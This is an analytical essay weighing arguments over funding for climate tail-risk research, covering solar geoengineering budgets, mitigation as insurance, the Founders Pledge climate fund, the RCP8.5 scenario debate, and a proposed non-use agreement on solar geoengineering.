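Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, pointed out that a start-up developing an unusual sensor may have almost no direct competitors, yet face intense competition from companies that do the same job with other technology. Similarly, few people may be working on stabilising a particular glacier, but everyone who cuts emissions also helps protect it. A donor has to ask what the glacier project would add to that effort.

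### What supporters would buy

The clearest funding target comes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which proposed in 2021 that the United States spend $100 million to $200 million on solar geoengineering research over five years, according to *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (Lowry, 2021). That is $20 million to $40 million a year, two to four times what the world was then spending, as estimated by the physicist David Keith in Axios' *Warming up to solar geoengineering* (2021).

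The money would cover 13 research areas, from how the particles behave in the atmosphere to public opinion and international conflict. Researchers would follow a code of conduct and list their projects in a public registry. They would release substances outdoors only if they could not get the answer from models, laboratory work or natural events such as volcanic eruptions. The programme would not aim at deployment, and it could end with a finding that the idea deserved no further work.

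The proposal was modest. It would have left most climate research money for mitigation and adaptation, and the programme would have cost 0.5% to 1% of the roughly $4 billion a year that US agencies spend on global change research. Supporters can therefore make their case without relying on the logarithmic formula, which would imply spending billions.

Private donors have a broader list. Stanford PACS's *How Philanthropy Can Help Tackle the Worst-Case Climate Change Scenarios*, an article that the university's philanthropy centre published, is by the donor behind the funder Outlier Projects. It recommends better forecasting of catastrophic risks and describes four organisations that Outlier Projects supports:

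- **Arete Glacier Initiative** studies how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet is changing and whether anyone could stabilise it.
- **Reflective** works on the science and governance of reflecting sunlight.
- **Spark** works on cutting methane emissions and removing methane from the air.
- **Carbon to Sea** funds research into helping the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide. It has raised more than $50 million and awarded more than $24 million in grants.

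The donor does not state budgets for the first three, and has an interest in persuading others to contribute. Removing greenhouse gases is also closer to mitigation than to tail research, although it could help if warming turned out worse than expected.

### From small spending to neglect

A small budget is evidence of neglect only if more money would be useful. For that to be true, researchers must have worthwhile projects they cannot already afford, and someone must be able to act on the results. Some items on the supporters' list meet these conditions much better than others.

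Funding for solar geoengineering has already reached the level the National Academies proposed. SRM360 counts $139 million in worldwide spending in 2021–2025, excluding the start-up Stardust. But the Academies envisaged a public American programme, and the US government has spent only about $26 million on the subject since 2007. Much of the money came from philanthropists and investors, without the coordinated oversight the Academies wanted. The strongest remaining case is for public research with open results, and it does not justify more money for just any solar geoengineering project.

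The case for more money is stronger for tipping points, where scientists can name specific gaps. Continuous measurements of the Atlantic circulation began only in the 2000s, and satellite records of the ice sheets in the 1990s. WCRP and IPCC report that these records are often too short to separate a lasting trend from slow natural swings. Observations of the Southern Ocean's circulation are sparse, and the most comprehensive climate models do not represent how ice sheets and ocean currents affect each other. Money can pay for new instruments and better models. Longer records also take time, but funding can keep existing instruments running and prevent gaps that would be impossible to fill later.

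Research on societal collapse is the hardest to judge. Kemp and colleagues admit that catastrophic risks are difficult to quantify even within models, and hope for rough guides to probability at best. Researchers may have avoided the subject because they saw no good way to study it, or because funders ignored it. A larger budget would achieve little in the first case but would help in the second. The quick, deliberately incomplete assessment that Stott and colleagues propose would be a fairly cheap way to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

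## The case that cutting emissions already covers the worst cases

Lower emissions make almost every catastrophe on the Climate Endgame agenda less likely, from failed harvests to collapsing ice sheets. Some economists and donors therefore regard mitigation as the world's main protection against climate tail risks. On their view, the ratio of one dollar in 48,000 understates spending on tail risks because it counts most of that protection as mainstream climate finance.

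A wind farm that lowers expected warming also lowers the chance of extreme warming, and there is no sensible way to divide its cost between the two. If analysts count the whole cost as mainstream climate finance, they leave its protection against extremes out of the comparison, but if they also count it as spending on extremes, they count the same dollar twice. *New report* (2016), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates this overlap by listing low-emissions technology alongside research on extreme risks and geoengineering as ways to work on the same danger.

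The economist Martin Weitzman made an early and influential version of this argument in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2010). In his examples, the main reason to limit greenhouse gases is to avoid very high temperatures, and lower expected warming is a secondary benefit. He admits that "insurance" is a loose word for this, because mitigation makes catastrophic damage less likely rather than compensating people for it afterwards.

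Ordinary insurance would not work for a climate catastrophe, because it would hit nearly everyone at once. Insurers can cover house fires because only a few houses burn in any year. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the price of carbon emissions partly as a question of how to pay for a risk that people cannot spread among themselves.

### How lower emissions thin the tail

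A simple formula shows why mitigation does more for the extremes than for the average:

**eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)**

The concentration is in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, with other greenhouse gases converted to the equivalent amount. It was about 280 ppm before the industrial revolution, so the logarithm gives the number of doublings since then. At 560 ppm the concentration has doubled once, and eventual warming equals climate sensitivity. 700 ppm is 1.32 doublings, and 550 ppm is 0.97.

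Suppose climate sensitivity has a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of being above 5°C, which is close to the IPCC's assessment, and follows a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. At 700 ppm, warming passes 4.5°C if sensitivity is above 3.4°C (4.5 ÷ 1.32), which has a 34% chance. At 550 ppm, sensitivity would have to be above 4.6°C, which has an 8% chance.

| | At 700 ppm | At 550 ppm | Reduction |
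|---|---|---|---|
| Median warming | 4.0°C | 2.9°C | 26% |
| Chance of more than 3°C | 82% | 47% | 43% |
| Chance of more than 4.5°C | 34% | 8% | 76% |
| Chance of more than 6°C | 9% | 1% | 89% |

These illustrative equilibrium figures describe where temperatures would settle if the greenhouse gas concentration stayed fixed for centuries. Warming in 2100 would be lower. The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The same cut in greenhouse gases reduces median warming by about a quarter and the chance of passing 6°C by nearly nine-tenths.

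Emissions cuts remove more or less of the tail risk depending on the tail's shape, which nobody knows. Weitzman used a slightly more pessimistic range for sensitivity and compared three distributions. Lowering concentrations from 700 to 550 ppm reduced the chance of at least 6°C of warming from 14% to 1% with a thin tail, from 14% to 3% with a lognormal one, and from 15% to 6% with a fat one. With his fat tail, this cut removes about 60% of the chance of reaching an extreme temperature, whether the threshold is 6°C or 12°C. Mitigation is still valuable in that case, but it leaves much more of the risk than it does with the thinner tails.

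The formula also assumes that sensitivity stays the same as the planet warms. *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) cites research indicating that feedbacks may get stronger at higher temperatures. If so, warming at 700 ppm would be greater than the table shows, and avoiding it would be worth more.

### Evidence from fuller models

The formula leaves out economics. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) includes it by using 100 climate-economy models assembled from published parts. Rennels and colleagues found the best emissions path for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. A path's "regret" in a model is how much worse it performs than that model's best path. The most robust path was the one with the smallest maximum regret.

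That path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Peak warming along it averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all the paths, the average is only slightly higher, at 2.6°C, but the range extends to 5°C. The robust path therefore reduces extreme warming much more than average warming, as in the simple formula.

The result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, roughly four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The worst regret is about fifteen times as large. Much of this comes from futures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so losses build up each year.

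Climate sensitivity plays a smaller part in these results than readers might assume from the temperatures, because Rennels and colleagues averaged each temperature path over many draws of a model's uncertain quantities. The 5°C at the top of their range is therefore an average for a bad combination of policy and future, and individual draws could be hotter.

Their work also shows that the world could be underinsured even if mitigation is the right insurance. A planner who treats all the models as equally likely and maximises the average outcome would reach zero emissions nearly thirty years later than on the robust path. Actual policies are also weaker than the robust path, since UNEP estimates that current policies would limit warming to 2.8°C.

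Mainstream climate finance, however, has already helped bring about the cheaper renewables and climate policies that made the old high-emissions pathways implausible. Very little of that money was labelled as tail-risk spending, yet it probably did more to rule out the hottest futures than any research programme on extremes has done.

Lower emissions also reduce the danger from tipping points. In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, Möller, Ernest Högner and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model of four connected parts of the Earth system that could tip. They warn that staying above 1.5°C permanently would make tipping substantially more likely. *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) reports that in climate models, many abrupt changes in land and vegetation start within the next few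 decades or earlier on every emissions pathway. But several kinds rarely finish except on the two highest pathways, because the others don't produce enough warming.

Even so, moving money from tail research to mitigation would not necessarily do more good. A year's funding for solar geoengineering is $44 million, which the world spends on climate finance about every 11 minutes at the 2025 rate. Moving it all into wind farms would make no noticeable difference to emissions. A donor who thinks mitigation is the best protection against extremes needs a way to achieve more per dollar than average climate spending does.

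### Choosing mitigation that works when policy fails

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, tries to do this through its Climate Fund. It looks for mitigation that would still work if mainstream climate policy failed. Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund, explained the reasoning in a July 2024 talk, published as *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*.

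Ackva starts from two curves. The first shows harm, which rises faster than temperature, so 3°C of warming is much more than twice as bad as 1.5°C. The second shows how likely each level of warming is by 2100, with 2°C to 3°C the most likely and the chances falling sharply on either side. Ackva multiplies harm by likelihood and finds that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth most in worlds with 2°C to 3°C of warming. Hotter worlds are worse, but they are so much less likely that they count for less.

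Suppose, for illustration, that a 2.5°C world has a 60% chance and a 4.5°C world has a 5% chance. If avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents $100 of harm in the cooler world and $400 in the hotter one, the cooler world contributes $60 to the expected value of avoiding that tonne and the hotter one contributes $20. The hotter world would contribute more only if a tonne did more than twelve times as much harm there. Some economists think harm could rise that steeply, so the finding that the cooler world contributes more is less certain than the method of weighting harm by probability.

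The fund used to put more weight on the extremes. Founders Pledge's earlier article *Help humanity be prepared for when shit hits the fan* considers what would have gone wrong if the world were heading for 6°C. Climate diplomacy would probably have broken down, wind and solar would probably have fallen short of hopes, and emerging economies would probably have grown rich on fossil fuels. There might also have been an explosion of economic growth, perhaps driven by AI. Ackva's later talk applies similar reasoning to less extreme futures. For example, if emissions are still high in the 2040s, the most optimistic forecasts for renewables will probably have failed.

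This changes which projects look best. Suppose climate policy has a 70% chance of succeeding, in which case an avoided tonne prevents $100 of harm, and a 30% chance of failing, in which case it prevents $300. A solar project would avoid 10 million tonnes if policy succeeds but 2 million if it fails. A geothermal project would avoid 4 million tonnes if policy succeeds and 8 million if it fails.

The solar project avoids an average of 7.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5.2 million for the geothermal project. But the geothermal project prevents more harm, about $1 billion compared with $880 million, because more of its reductions come when each tonne does the most damage. Ackva therefore aims to minimise expected damage rather than emissions.

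The fund also tries to influence how other people's money is spent. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts society's climate spending at about 200 times climate philanthropy, and concludes that donors can achieve most by improving policy. The fund spreads its money across projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons, and gives special attention to those that would help in the worst futures.

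### What the fund buys

In 2025 the fund granted $38.8 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment*. The largest share, $22.8 million, went through DEPLOY/US, an organisation that supports right-of-centre climate groups in the United States. Together these groups had been receiving about $30 million a year, while their counterparts on the left received more than $300 million. The fund reasoned that climate policy would be very fragile if only one party supported it.

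Another $5 million went to Quantified Carbon, which studies how to run existing Asian coal plants on low-carbon heat. Many of those plants are new, and their owners are unlikely to close them early. The fund also gave $3.5 million to keep a network of US energy innovation advocates together after its main funder, Breakthrough Energy, closed its policy programme.

The fund received a further $60 million from an anonymous donor in 2026, bringing its total donations to more than $178 million, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026). It planned to grant at least $40 million during the year. More than $3.5 million of that, some of it from a partner charity, was for European policy. According to Founders Pledge's *Why We’re Deploying $3M+ into European Climate Policy* (2026), the energy crisis following the Iran war had raised the chances of both a backlash against climate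 policy and a stronger push for clean energy. The grants defend the European Union's carbon market, promote geothermal energy and press for reform of the EU Innovation Fund. The Innovation Fund has about €40 billion to spend by 2034 but has paid out less than 3% of the money it has awarded. Other 2026 grants support right-of-centre climate work in Europe and Japan, and more research on coal plants in China.

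These grants all fund energy technology or climate politics, so a donor can take bad outcomes seriously without paying for research on tipping points or solar geoengineering.

The fund's main political forecast has held up well. In 2021 its staff warned that support for climate policy could collapse, and in 2025 the United States cut its tax credits for wind and solar power. But Ackva and colleagues admit that they began investing heavily to guard against political risks only in 2023. It is harder to judge whether the grants reduce damage, because nobody can run a randomised trial of climate lobbying and most of the evidence for the fund's successes comes from the fund itself.

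Its method also addresses only one source of extreme warming. The article about a 6°C future notes that warming depends on both emissions and climate sensitivity, but its argument covers only emissions. High sensitivity is now the more likely cause of very high warming. The fund's projects would still help if sensitivity is high, because each avoided tonne would then prevent more warming, but they would not be enough.

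### What emissions cuts cannot do

Kaufhold et al. (2025), in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming*, tested how far emissions cuts can protect against high climate sensitivity. They simulated the next thousand years under three low-to-intermediate emissions scenarios, which usually lead to peak warming of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C, assuming a climate sensitivity of about 3°C. When the sensitivity was raised to 5°C, peak warming more than doubled in every scenario. Even the lowest scenario, which would normally meet the Paris Agreement's most ambitious goal, passed 3°C.

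The simple formula gives a smaller increase: if sensitivity rises from 3°C to 5°C and the concentration stays the same, warming rises by two-thirds. But people control only their own emissions, and in a hotter world, thawing permafrost, wetlands and other natural sources release more carbon dioxide and methane, which cause further warming. These feedbacks produced about half of the extra warming in the simulations. The worked example makes mitigation look more reliable than it is because it assumes that governments can choose a concentration and keep to it.

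High sensitivity is also a reason to cut emissions more. It would raise peak warming in the highest of the three scenarios from about 3°C to more than 6°C, so choosing a lower scenario would prevent much more warming than it would if sensitivity were lower. Kaufhold et al. find that keeping warming to 2°C requires both low emissions and a sensitivity below 3.5°C, and governments can control only emissions.

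Mitigation also takes a long time to lower carbon dioxide concentrations. Weitzman cites a study of what would happen if all human carbon dioxide emissions suddenly stopped. As a rough rule, about 70% of the rise above 280 ppm would remain after a century, and about 40% after a thousand years. If the concentration peaked at 550 ppm, it would still be about 470 ppm a hundred years later. With a climate sensitivity of 5°C, holding the concentration at 470 ppm would eventually cause 3.7°C of warming.

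Weitzman concludes that governments should cut emissions early instead of waiting to find out how bad the problem is. The same figures also support preparing a faster response. If scientists discover in 2050 that the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, cutting emissions will prevent further harm but do little about the carbon dioxide already in the air. Solar geoengineering could cool the planet within a few years, but it has dangers of its own. Removing carbon dioxide would address the cause but would probably take decades.

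Emissions cuts also provide no warning. A government could meet every climate target and still not know that the Atlantic circulation was close to collapse. Ocean instruments and better models might reveal this, and they cost very little compared with mitigation. Monitoring is useful even if emissions fall quickly, because many abrupt changes on land start early and people living nearby would need to prepare for them.

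Adaptation, the other part of mainstream climate finance, offers narrower protection. It does not make extreme warming less likely, and defences work only up to the level they were designed for, such as the five-metre limit suggested for London's flood defences.

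## The case that extreme warming is already overstudied

Some critics of the Climate Endgame agenda reject its premise that extreme warming is understudied. They think climate scientists have studied it for more than a decade, often by assuming a coal boom that was never likely, and that more of this work would draw attention away from the futures people will probably face. Both sides have tried to settle the matter by counting words in IPCC reports, but their counts support opposite conclusions.

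### Temperatures and scenarios

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, compared how often the IPCC mentions each level of warming with how likely that level is. They counted every temperature written in the form "3°C" in the fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014, and in the special reports up to 2020. They took their probabilities from a 2015 book that Weitzman co-wrote.

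If carbon dioxide reaches 700 ppm, those probabilities give about a two-thirds chance of at least 3°C of warming, but temperatures that high accounted for just over 10% of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% chance but accounted for less than 1% of mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

Even the few high temperature figures often did not refer to global average warming. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts mentions 8°C three times, but one mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that suits salmon.

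Jehn and a slightly different team repeated the exercise in 2022 with IPCC reports going back to the first assessment. The first four assessments covered warming above and below 2°C roughly equally. In the sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions exceed 2°C, and 1.5°C alone accounts for 49%. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C explains little of this, since the 1.5°C share is still 45% without it.

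*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022), a letter replying to "Climate Endgame", counts mentions of emissions scenarios instead. Roughly half of the mentions in the impacts volumes of the fifth and sixth assessments are of two scenarios: RCP8.5, the highest in the fifth, and SSP5-8.5, its successor in the sixth. Both assume 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100, enough to warm the planet by 4°C to 5°C. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke adds that a simple Google Scholar search found about 20 studies a day using these scenarios in 2022.

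Both counts can be right. Suppose an IPCC volume describes ten flood studies that each compare RCP8.5 with a low-emissions scenario and give no temperatures. Half of the scenario mentions are then of an extreme scenario. Suppose a policy chapter also mentions 1.5°C or 2°C, the Paris Agreement's limits, 86 times and higher temperatures 14 times. Only 14% of the temperature mentions then exceed 2°C, even though every flood study examined a very hot world.

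A critic made much the same point to Jehn in an online discussion of the two studies. He argued that nearly every graph in the impacts volumes shows results for RCP8.5, and that temperature mentions had shifted because the Paris Agreement gave everyone two temperatures to write about. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in temperatures was much larger. He also thought temperatures mattered more than scenarios, because temperature determines the damage and each scenario covers a wide range of temperatures.

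The critic has the stronger argument on physical impacts. If scientists were losing interest in hot worlds, mentions of RCP8.5 should have fallen. Another participant usefully suggested checking how many of the low temperatures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "well below". Jehn's evidence also depends on the assumed concentration. Jehn and colleagues expected stated policies to lead to about 550 ppm, and at that level the mentions roughly match the probabilities once they exclude the special report on 1.5°C.

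During the discussion, Jehn said he saw the research gap mostly between 2°C and 3.5°C. That is close to the warming expected under current policies, so it is hardly a gap in tail-risk research. Burgess and colleagues also want more work on plausible futures, and they cite 2.1°C to 3.5°C as the range for a plausible high-end emissions scenario. The two sides are closer on which temperatures need more study than the titles of their papers suggest.

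The scenario count suggests that general climate science spends more on extreme warming than any labelled budget would show, but it doesn't measure how much more. A team that has already built a flood model can add RCP8.5 to its runs for little extra money, so a scenario that gets half of the mentions may not get half of the spending.

### What a hot scenario leaves out

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the Climate Endgame team argues that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scenario such as RCP8.5 specifies emissions. Many researchers have used it to estimate how much maize yields would fall in a much hotter Iowa, but far fewer have studied whether exporting countries would then ban food sales, whether importers could feed their cities, and which governments would collapse.

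The way modellers build scenarios supports this reply. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the seven scenarios that modellers published in April 2026. They ask the teams that produce the emissions projections to leave out all effects of climate change on farming, energy use and economic growth. This is sensible, because other researchers will estimate those effects later and would otherwise count them twice. But it means that even the hottest scenario describes a society that keeps burning fuel as if the heat did it no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out these effects matters most for the high-emissions scenarios, where the impacts would be largest.

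Burgess and colleagues also argue that plausible warming would not be catastrophic. They cite economic losses of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100 for warming of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. They also note that income per person more than doubles in most countries by then, even in a pessimistic scenario. After a 15% loss, a doubled income would still be 1.7 times its original level.

Kemp and colleagues answer that it is poor risk management to rely on estimates of likely damages from economic models with well-known flaws. The study Burgess and colleagues cite is a statistical comparison of countries rather than one of these models, but a similar objection applies. Past data show how economies respond to somewhat warmer years, but include no example of an industrial world at 3°C of warming. The estimates may be reasonable for ordinary damage and still be of almost no help in judging the risk of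 famine or state failure.

Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should explore low-probability catastrophes, even at moderate warming. Their evidence is therefore a good reason not to fund more impact studies of a coal-heavy future, but a much weaker reason not to study how societies break down.

### Five risks of one per cent

The two sides also disagree over a calculation. Kemp and colleagues list five layers at which disaster could occur: human emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts of climate change, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. That leaves about a 5% chance that at least one does not.

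Pielke calls this a simple mathematical mistake. He argues that the risks in a cascade should be multiplied, which gives 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. That is 500 million times lower than the figure he disputes.

The chance is 5% if a catastrophe at any one layer is enough, and one in ten billion if all five layers must go wrong and none affects the others. Kemp and colleagues state the first assumption, so their 5% is not an arithmetical error.

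Climate change falls between these two cases. High emissions cause harm only if the planet warms and something people depend on fails, so a bad result in one layer is not enough. But the layers don't all have to produce one-in-a-hundred results, and they are far from independent. More warming makes crop failures more likely, crop failures put weak governments under strain, and frightened governments may make things worse by hoarding food or going to war.

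The case requires multiplying conditional probabilities (the chance of each step given the steps before it) along each route to disaster, then adding the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance of more than 3.5°C of warming, that this much warming brings a 20% chance of a world food crisis, and that a food crisis has a 5% chance of causing large-scale societal collapse. The chance of collapse by this route is 0.1%. Now suppose that less warming, which has a 90% chance, brings only a 2% chance of a food crisis, and that the crisis is just as likely to lead to collapse. The chance of collapse by this second route is 0.09%.

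The total is 0.19%, or about one in 530. That is far below 5%, but 19 million times higher than one in ten billion. Nearly half of the danger in this invented example comes from moderate warming, because moderate warming is much more likely. Kemp and colleagues make the same point when they accuse their critics of confusing catastrophe with high temperatures.

Climate models can help estimate the first number in the chain, but nobody has good estimates of the others, and more simulations of the RCP8.5 scenario would not provide them.

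### The retirement of RCP8.5

The critics won much of the argument about emissions when Van Vuuren and colleagues left SSP5-8.5 out of the new set of scenarios as implausible. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by the climate scientists Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains how the scenario became so influential. Its designers chose it in about 2011 to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile of those then available. Under this scenario, coal use would rise fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions would triple.

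Many researchers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built it and the climate scientists who used it communicated badly with each other. Ritchie, who co-wrote the 2022 letter, had already questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow the RCP8.5 pathway.

The top scenario fell partly because of cheaper renewables and climate policy. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency where van Vuuren works, adds that emissions have followed a middle path since the old scenarios began, so any new projection starts lower. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that progress on technology and policy accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the current path. The other 1°C is due to RCP8.5 never having been a likely future.

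Its replacement is called High. The designers wanted emissions "as high as plausible", so they assume that governments abandon climate policy, international cooperation weakens and renewables stop getting cheaper so quickly. A scenario called Medium keeps the policies of 2025 in place. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran both through a simple climate model, along with the old top scenario:

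| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |

Every run of the Medium scenario uses the same emissions, so the range from 2.2°C to 3.9°C comes entirely from uncertainty about how the planet will respond. This uncertainty has two parts, climate sensitivity and the carbon feedbacks that Kaufhold et al. simulated. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather notes that strong feedbacks could raise concentrations under a fairly low emissions path to the level normally expected from the next higher path.

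Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C under the Medium scenario at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance of reaching 4°C by 2150 is about 60%, and the chance of reaching 5°C is roughly 20%. Extreme warming has become less likely this century, and much of the remaining risk now falls in the next.

Pielke criticised Kemp and colleagues for saying that the world was on track for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, because the estimate used emissions data only up to 2015. He preferred an upper figure of 2.9°C. Hausfather's new range for current policies is almost the same as the one Pielke rejected, and its midpoint is Pielke's upper figure of 2.9°C.

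Van Vuuren does not think the temperatures of RCP8.5 can be ruled out. In a Carbon Brief interview, *Prof Detlef van Vuuren*, he points to climate sensitivity and carbon feedbacks, and says the High scenario would reach similar heating by 2150. He lives in the Netherlands and wants his government to plan its dikes for more than the best guess. In Harvey (2026), *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, similarly argues for keeping a worst case because people buy insurance against the worst outcome rather than the likely one.

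Morris also blames the confusion over RCP8.5 on scientists' reluctance to say how likely each scenario is, which left users to guess. Van Vuuren and colleagues have again declined to give probabilities, arguing that these depend on subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. That is true, but deciding which emissions are plausible also depends on such judgements. Even a rough label, such as "hotter than nine in ten futures without climate policy", might have kept many people from mistaking RCP8.5 for a forecast.

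The change to the High scenario may eventually weaken the claim that scientists overstudy extreme warming. For more than a decade, anyone who ran the standard top scenario got more than 4°C of warming by 2100, whether or not they were interested in extremes. With High, a typical model will give about 3.3°C. The new simulations will run to 2150 and most will let carbon feedbacks vary, which will produce some hotter results, but researchers who want to study 4°C or 5°C this century will increasingly have to seek out the most sensitive models. Funders could ask for such studies directly, and the studies would not have to assume an implausible amount of coal.

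The older studies also still have some value. An estimate of what 4.5°C would do to rice yields still applies if high climate sensitivity causes the warming. It is less reliable as a projection for 2100, because the study may have assumed a population, an income level and a speed of warming that no longer match that temperature.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe do harm

Burgess and colleagues also think that overemphasising catastrophe is politically dangerous. Their main example is the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Inaccurate predictions of disaster contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries, including up to 100 million coerced abortions under China's one-child policy. They add that fascist movements have used environmental fears to oppose immigration, and that Sri Lanka's hasty ban on synthetic fertilisers in 2021 contributed to an economic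 crisis. They also cite an international survey in which 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives.

Kemp and colleagues reply that democracies need accurate information about extreme risks, and that false reassurance can also cause bad policy. They want citizens to deliberate over the findings, to guard against leaders who might use them to justify emergency powers. They think informed discussion would cause less distress than silence or speculation about doom.

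The historical examples are serious, but they mostly show the harm done by confident, mistaken predictions. Careful research might have exposed the errors in the overpopulation forecasts sooner. The survey is also weak evidence because it measures distress about climate change in general and cannot separate the effect of research on extremes from the effects of news reports or recent floods.

Pielke also disputes the claim by Kemp and colleagues that disarmament benefited from research on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight after a nuclear war. He quotes the historian Lawrence Badash, who concluded that the scientists failed politically because the Reagan administration claimed its arms build-up was preventing such a disaster. Both accounts could be true, since a finding can encourage campaigners without persuading a government.

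Another complaint is that campaigners keep redefining catastrophe. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* says they moved the danger point from 5°C to 3°C as warming projections fell. Some of them may have done so for effect, but there is also a scientific reason to worry more about 3°C than before. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC, in its last assessment, raised its estimate of the risk at a given temperature in all five broad categories it tracks.

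The clearest political damage so far has been to scientists' credibility. When news of RCP8.5's retirement spread in May 2026, President Trump called its projections "climate alarmism". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, claimed in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had underpinned tens of thousands of studies and misinformed costly regulations. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the change was an easy target for people with an interest in having no climate policy. It would have been harder to attack if fewer researchers had described RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario, as business as usual.

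## The case against funding solar geoengineering research

Many opponents of solar geoengineering would like its research budget cut to zero. They think research brings a dangerous technology closer to use and gives governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly. If they are right, more funding would do harm, and the ratio of one dollar in 48,000 reflects good judgement by funders.

### The proposed non-use agreement

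*Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022), a paper by sixteen scholars, proposes an international agreement against the technology. Their main objection is political, because somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to release the particles, how long to continue and who should pay for any harm. The effects would differ from country to country, so the scholars think every country should share control and the most vulnerable should have a veto.

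No existing institution could provide binding global control of solar geoengineering. The UN General Assembly cannot make binding decisions, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Biermann and colleagues doubt that the United States or Russia would let a vote of all countries decide how to use such a technology. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked even a proposal for UNEP to assess geoengineering. Yet stratospheric aerosol injection may be cheap enough for a few countries to start it against everyone else's wishes.

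Under the proposed agreement, governments would promise to:

1. stop their national agencies funding the development of the technology;
2. ban outdoor experiments in areas they control;
3. refuse to grant patents on it;
4. never deploy it, even if someone else develops it;
5. oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies, including in IPCC assessments.

The agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, and would not restrict general climate research. Biermann and colleagues do not think every country needs to join. They expect a broad coalition to discourage foundations and companies too, until the field loses its support and funding. They cite earlier restrictions on biological weapons, mining in Antarctica and fertilising the ocean with iron.

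Climate research would be hard to separate from the development of solar geoengineering. A computer study of how reflective particles would affect the Indian monsoon could help a government plan a release, but it could also help India object to one. Biermann and colleagues would judge a project partly by the purpose stated in its funding request. That test would probably rule out public funding for much of ARIA's £57 million cooling programme while allowing studies of how volcanic eruptions cool the planet.

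### Campaigners and African governments

The Heinrich Böll Foundation wants funders to move their money from solar geoengineering to proven ways of tackling the causes of climate change. In its 2026 report, Sanborn and Sapinski object that the technique would need constant upkeep. Particles stay in the stratosphere for about a year, so someone would have to keep replacing them, in growing amounts if emissions continued. If the releases stopped suddenly, the warming they had hidden would return quickly, which is known as termination shock.

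Sanborn and Sapinski also doubt that research can settle whether the technique is safe. They think no outdoor test short of full deployment could give complete answers, and models leave out much of the real climate. Small tests could still build political support for the technique and make it harder to abandon. Some opponents also worry about discussing rules for it. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* warns that such talks could make the technology seem a normal policy option, and argues that no just and safe system of rules is possible.

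Another objection is that the research may serve its donors' interests. Sanborn and Sapinski found that more than half of the 33 foundations and investment firms funding the field got their money from technology businesses. They suspect some of these donors of wanting to protect their industry from rapid decarbonisation. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that the world would need far more energy and would probably have to use geoengineering as a stopgap. However, the source of a donor's fortune is weak evidence of motive, and nine-tenths of the recipients were universities or government research organisations.

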